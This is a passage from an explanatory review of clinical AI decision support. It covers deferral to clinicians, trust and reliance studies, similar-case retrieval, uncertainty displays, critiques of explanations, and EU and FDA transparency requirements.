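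Newer methods also learn whether to show the clinician the AI's opinion. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. Radiologists alone, the AI alone and radiologists with AI were each right about 92% of the time, and ordinary deferral did no better. Accuracy reached 97.5% when the system could choose between all three. But a version that was given only the disease in question, with no information about the image, did equally well, so the system had apparently learned which option was best for each disease rather than which patients were difficult. Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' readings, so the result doesn't show how the method would work with a particular doctor.

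### When deferred cases are hard for everyone

One objection to deferral is that scans that are hard for the model may also be hard for clinicians. Suppose clinicians are right on 90% of 1,000 cases, so they would make 100 errors if they read them all. The model answers 700 cases with 21 errors and defers 300. If clinicians are also right on 90% of the deferred cases, they add 30 errors, for a total of 51. If they are right on only 75%, they add 75, for a total of 96. Deferral would then still save 70% of the readings, but it would hardly reduce errors.

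Studies such as CoDoC partly answer this objection because they use clinicians' actual readings of the same cases, so the results already reflect how difficult the deferred cases are. The objection is also weaker where people and models find different things difficult. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. Sending each case to the more suitable reader reduced the need for radiologists by 74% to 92%. Uncertain cases can also go to both the radiologist and the model. In the retrospective study *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, unaided radiologists had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.88 when their decisions were combined with the AI's in uncertain cases.

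Stored readings cannot show whether clinicians decide differently when they know the AI has abstained. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided on treatment for written cases based on real patients with breathing failure. After three cases without AI, each clinician was randomly assigned to see all the AI's predictions or to see a message in place of those likely to be wrong. For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its prediction. Hiding the prediction recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then failed to treat significantly more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. The study used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so a real system would probably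 hide the wrong ones less reliably.

There is little prospective evidence on deferral itself. MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, used AI risk scores to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, but a radiologist still read every one. COMPOSER has been in live use, and *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after its introduction in two emergency departments. According to Physician's Weekly, in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%. Other changes in care between 2021 and 2023 could explain some of that drop. The study also evaluated the warning system as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of COMPOSER's ability to abstain.

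## How clinicians use similar cases and uncertainty estimates

A similar case or a well-calibrated probability improves care only if the clinician responds to it sensibly. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Trust is an attitude towards the system, and a clinician who trusts a system a great deal can still use it badly.

### Measuring trust and reliance

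Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both in an online experiment with 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider again. The advice was wrong for 5 of the 24 pictures. A questionnaire with items such as "I believe in the system" gave a trust score. For reliance, Küper and colleagues computed the weight of advice:

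$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\text{final rating} - \text{first rating}}{\text{advice} - \text{first rating}}$$

A dermatologist who changes an estimate from 30 to 40 after receiving advice of 80 has moved a fifth of the way toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.2. The weight measures how far the advice moved the dermatologist, but not whether it should have. To judge that, one has to look at cases where either the first answer or the advice was wrong, but not both.

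| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |

The dermatologists mostly resisted wrong advice, but they also missed nine in ten chances to correct a mistake. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas following the AI every time would have given 79%. The reported spread implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.6 points for the gain. The paper also reports a standardised effect size (Cohen's d) of 4.5, which would be enormous, but its other figures imply about 0.2.

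Dermatologists with higher trust scores accepted more advice, both right and wrong, so they did better on the first row of the table and worse on the second. Their trust did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in only 11 of 57 studies.

### Reader studies of similar cases

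Pathologists who are unsure of a diagnosis often look for similar images in textbooks or online. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes a search tool for this purpose called SMILY. A deep network represents each image as a vector, and SMILY retrieves the past biopsy images whose vectors are closest to that of the new image. The pathologist can then crop the image to the relevant part, mark good examples among the results, or move a slider to see more or less of a feature such as fused glands. The slider shifts the image's vector in a direction that separates images with the feature from images without it. About 20 labelled images were enough to find a usable direction.

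Twelve pathologists each assessed six difficult prostate images, three with SMILY and three with a plain ranked list of similar images. On seven-point scales, they rated SMILY's results more useful (4.7 vs. 3.7) and the system much more benevolent, one component of trust (5.8 vs. 2.6). Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.55), but with 36 readings per version, the study could have detected only a very large difference. Both versions showed similar cases, so the experiment tested SMILY's search tools, not whether seeing similar cases helps.

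The pathologists' comments may be more useful than the ratings. The pathologists also wanted to see the most similar images from other diagnoses as a safeguard, similar to the idea behind the four-neighbour comparison for discharge notes. Irrelevant matches lowered their trust, while unexpected ones made some of them wonder whether they had missed something.

Later studies compared readings with and without a search tool. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022), eight radiologists diagnosed lung disease on 108 chest CT scans. In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025), 36 radiologists each read eight MRI scans and had the tool for four of them. Radiologists in both studies could always use their normal references, such as the website Radiopaedia.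 *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* tested trainees under similar conditions. *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (Pogarell and colleagues, 2021) instead compared the tool with no help.

The intervals in the table are rough, because they treat every reading as independent.

| Study | Comparison | Accuracy without the tool | With the tool | Difference |
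|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röhrich and colleagues | Normal references | 44.9% | 46.7% | 2 points (−8 to 11) |
| Rumberger and colleagues | Normal references | 63.2% | 73.6% | 10 points (0 to 21) |
| *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system* | Normal references | 35.7% | 53.6% | 18 points (p = 0.30) |
| Pogarell and colleagues, novices | No help | 30% | 85% | 55 points, from three readers |

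The large gain for novices is weak evidence of how much similar cases would help in a hospital, where a radiologist can open a reference website. Pogarell and colleagues' readers also had a built-in textbook in the second round, so the similar cases were not their only help.

The abstract of Röhrich and colleagues' paper gives "overall" accuracy as 34.7% without the tool and 42.2% with it, but these figures cover only the readings in which the radiologist looked something up. Across all readings, accuracy hardly differed. Reading time fell by 31% with the tool, but all the radiologists read without it first and with it about a year later, so experience may explain part of the reduction.

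Rumberger and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 56% with normal references alone to 71% with the search tool alone, but this comparison groups readings by the help radiologists chose to use. Without the tool, radiologists used no reference for 43 of 144 readings, typically because they recognised the disease at once, and they got about 80% of these right. The 56% figure leaves out those readings, which makes the normal references look worse. With the tool available, radiologists went without any reference only 11 times, so more of the easy cases probably stayed in the comparison. The figures in the table avoid this problem because they compare readings by whether the tool was available.

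Even there, accuracy fell on 9 of the 48 cases when the tool was available, and on three of these it fell from 67% to zero. Rumberger and colleagues did not test whether confusing matches had misled the radiologists. *Mind the gap*, a review of image search in radiology, warns that even the most similar case can mislead if nobody has reliably confirmed its diagnosis, for instance by biopsy.

All these tools served mainly as reference works. None of the studies appears to have tested whether similar cases help a clinician notice that a network's prediction is wrong, and no reader study from 2026 seems to have tested this either.

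### Probabilities, sets and flags

According to the review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, clinicians want to see similar cases and to know how certain an output is and which features mattered. There is much less evidence on how seeing this information changes their decisions.

The clearest experiment on prediction sets, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), was not medical. Participants chose one label for each item with no help, with a fixed-length list of labels, or with a conformal prediction set. The lists and sets came from the same model and contained the true label equally often, but participants were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the lists. A likely reason is that a short conformal set suggests an easy case, while the length of a fixed list gives no information about difficulty.

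*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that, in theory, the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. Suppose missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor with a calibrated probability should then order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A set containing "benign" and "cancer" isn't enough to decide whether to order one, because the chance of cancer could be 3% or 50%. Sets are more useful for deciding which diagnoses still need to be ruled out.

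Studies with clinicians rarely isolate the effect of showing a probability. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists first graded eye photographs alone, then saw the predicted class and its confidence together, so any gain at that step could have come from the class alone. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, the AI's slider position looked like a confidence level, but the researchers varied it at random within a narrow range, so it couldn't have helped the dermatologists identify the five wrong pieces of advice.

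The best evidence on "uncertain" flags is the 2025 experiment, in which hiding predictions that were likely to be wrong reduced overreliance but left more patients who needed treatment untreated. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. Apparently no trial with clinicians has directly compared probabilities, prediction sets and flags, so hospitals can't yet choose a format based on results.

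### The case against relying on explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current explanation methods cannot justify an individual decision. A heat map may show that a network used the lower left lung, but the clinician still has to guess whether it used fluid in the lung, the edge of the heart or a flaw in the image. People tend to assume it used whatever they would have looked for themselves, which makes the network seem more sensible than it may be. The explanation is also an approximation with its own errors. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on thorough testing on relevant patients, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

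*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, which for example overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5). Adding heat maps recovered only 2.3 of those points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may not have helped.

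Other studies give mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that measured how explanations changed clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRIs. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

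Dermatologists gained somewhat more in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The average of their sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% with predictions alone (95% interval 77.0 to 82.6) to 82.7% with explanations added (80.3 to 85.0). Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved and 20 got worse. These averages also don't show whether the explanations help when the model is wrong. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) repeat the warning in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation can persuade without being good evidence that the prediction is reliable.

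### Do matched cases escape these objections?

Andrew Beam co-wrote both the critique and the work on exemplar auditing, and the two are partly compatible. A clinician cannot check what a heat map implies about the network, but someone can check the diagnosis of the real patient in a matched case. A data team can also count how often predictions with such matches were right, as Schmaltz and Rasooly did for their protein data. These counts are a form of validation for a group of similar cases, and they are much closer than a heat map to what Ghassemi and colleagues ask for.

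The clinician can see that the network places two patients close together but still has to guess why. They will probably assume a medical reason, but a shared template or scanner could produce the same match.

Similar cases can expose a network's bias if their stored labels are accurate, but may not if the labels contain the same bias. Suppose a network predicts pneumonia for nearly everyone over 80, and an 84-year-old with heart failure arrives. The 25 most similar stored patients may all be over 80. If only 12 of them had pneumonia, probably few of their labels will match the prediction, and a clinician who reads the cases can see the conflict. But if doctors at the hospital used to overdiagnose pneumonia in old patients, the stored labels contain the same error, and 22 of the 25 cases may appear to support the prediction.

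Confirmed diagnoses would protect against wrong labels, but the support set could still be unrepresentative. If most of the stored patients over 80 came from a ward that specialised in pneumonia, their cases could mislead doctors elsewhere in the hospital even if every label were correct.

The argument for matched cases also assumes that clinicians read them critically. If a prediction is wrong, a convincing picture of another patient with the predicted disease might mislead a busy doctor more than a heat map would. Until someone tests this, the stronger argument for matched cases is that they support reliability estimates and help data teams find errors.

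### A screen that combines the three

A screen for a chest X-ray network could first ask for the clinician's own impression, as Küper and colleagues did. The prediction then can't influence that first judgement, and the hospital can later measure how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice. Next, the screen could show something like this invented example:

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
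| Prediction | Pneumonia |
| Reliability | Of 240 earlier patients with this prediction and similar matches, 221 had pneumonia (92%) |
| Closest patient with pneumonia | Woman, 71, confirmed by culture |
| Closest patient without pneumonia | Man, 68, heart failure confirmed by ultrasound |
| Warning, if needed | Few stored patients are under 18 |

The 240 patients should come from the calibration set, and the screen should mark any match that comes from an earlier visit by the same patient. Showing the closest patient without the disease gives the clinician a reason to consider an alternative, which the pathologists wanted.

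If the system declines to answer, it should give the reason and not just report "uncertain", because the clinician's next step depends on the reason. If no stored patient closely resembles the current one, the clinician should be wary of anything the network produces for this patient. If the most similar patients have different diagnoses, another test might distinguish between those diagnoses.

If a clinician uses a search tool like SMILY's to crop the scan and search again, the new matches no longer show what the network compared when it made the prediction, and the 92% doesn't apply to them. Cai and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since users can keep refining the search until the results fit the diagnosis they favour.

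A hospital should test for at least these misreadings before it relies on the screen:

| Misreading | Possible test |
|---|---|
| A similar case proves the diagnosis | Show wrong predictions with and without convincing matches, and compare how often clinicians accept them |
| A matched case's share of 0.6 means a 60% chance of disease | Ask clinicians to estimate the chance |
| The 92% takes account of everything known about the patient | Add a test result that the network never received, and see whether clinicians adjust their estimate |
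| "Uncertain" means probably healthy | Count the ill patients whom clinicians leave untreated |

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons attached to the AI's insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. A hospital could test the use of similar cases in the same way, by replacing the nearest patients with randomly chosen patients who have the same diagnosis. If clinicians accept the prediction just as often, they find the pictures convincing but aren't using them to judge whether the prediction is right.

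Such a test needs about 390 readings of wrong predictions in each group to have 80% power to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in how often clinicians accept them. It needs more if each clinician reads many wrong predictions. If the model errs on one case in ten, an ordinary mix of cases would have to include about 3,900 readings per group. Researchers can add more cases that the model gets wrong, but clinicians may then become more suspicious of its predictions than they would be at work.

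### What regulators ask developers to show

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. Neither article specifically requires matched cases or a probability for each patient.

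Most medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The start of these duties is therefore also postponed to 2 August 2028, a date that another law firm, Cobalt, confirms. The separate proposal on medical devices could still change that.

American guidance is more detailed about what users should see, but it is not binding. The FDA developed it with the Canadian and British regulators and announced it on 13 June 2024 (Tazbaz, 2024, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*). *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* recommends giving the basis for an output when this is available and easy to understand. It also recommends disclosing confidence intervals, known failure modes and patient groups with little data. On-screen warnings may be appropriate at high-risk steps or when the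 input has certain features. A message that few stored patients resemble the new one would be such a warning.
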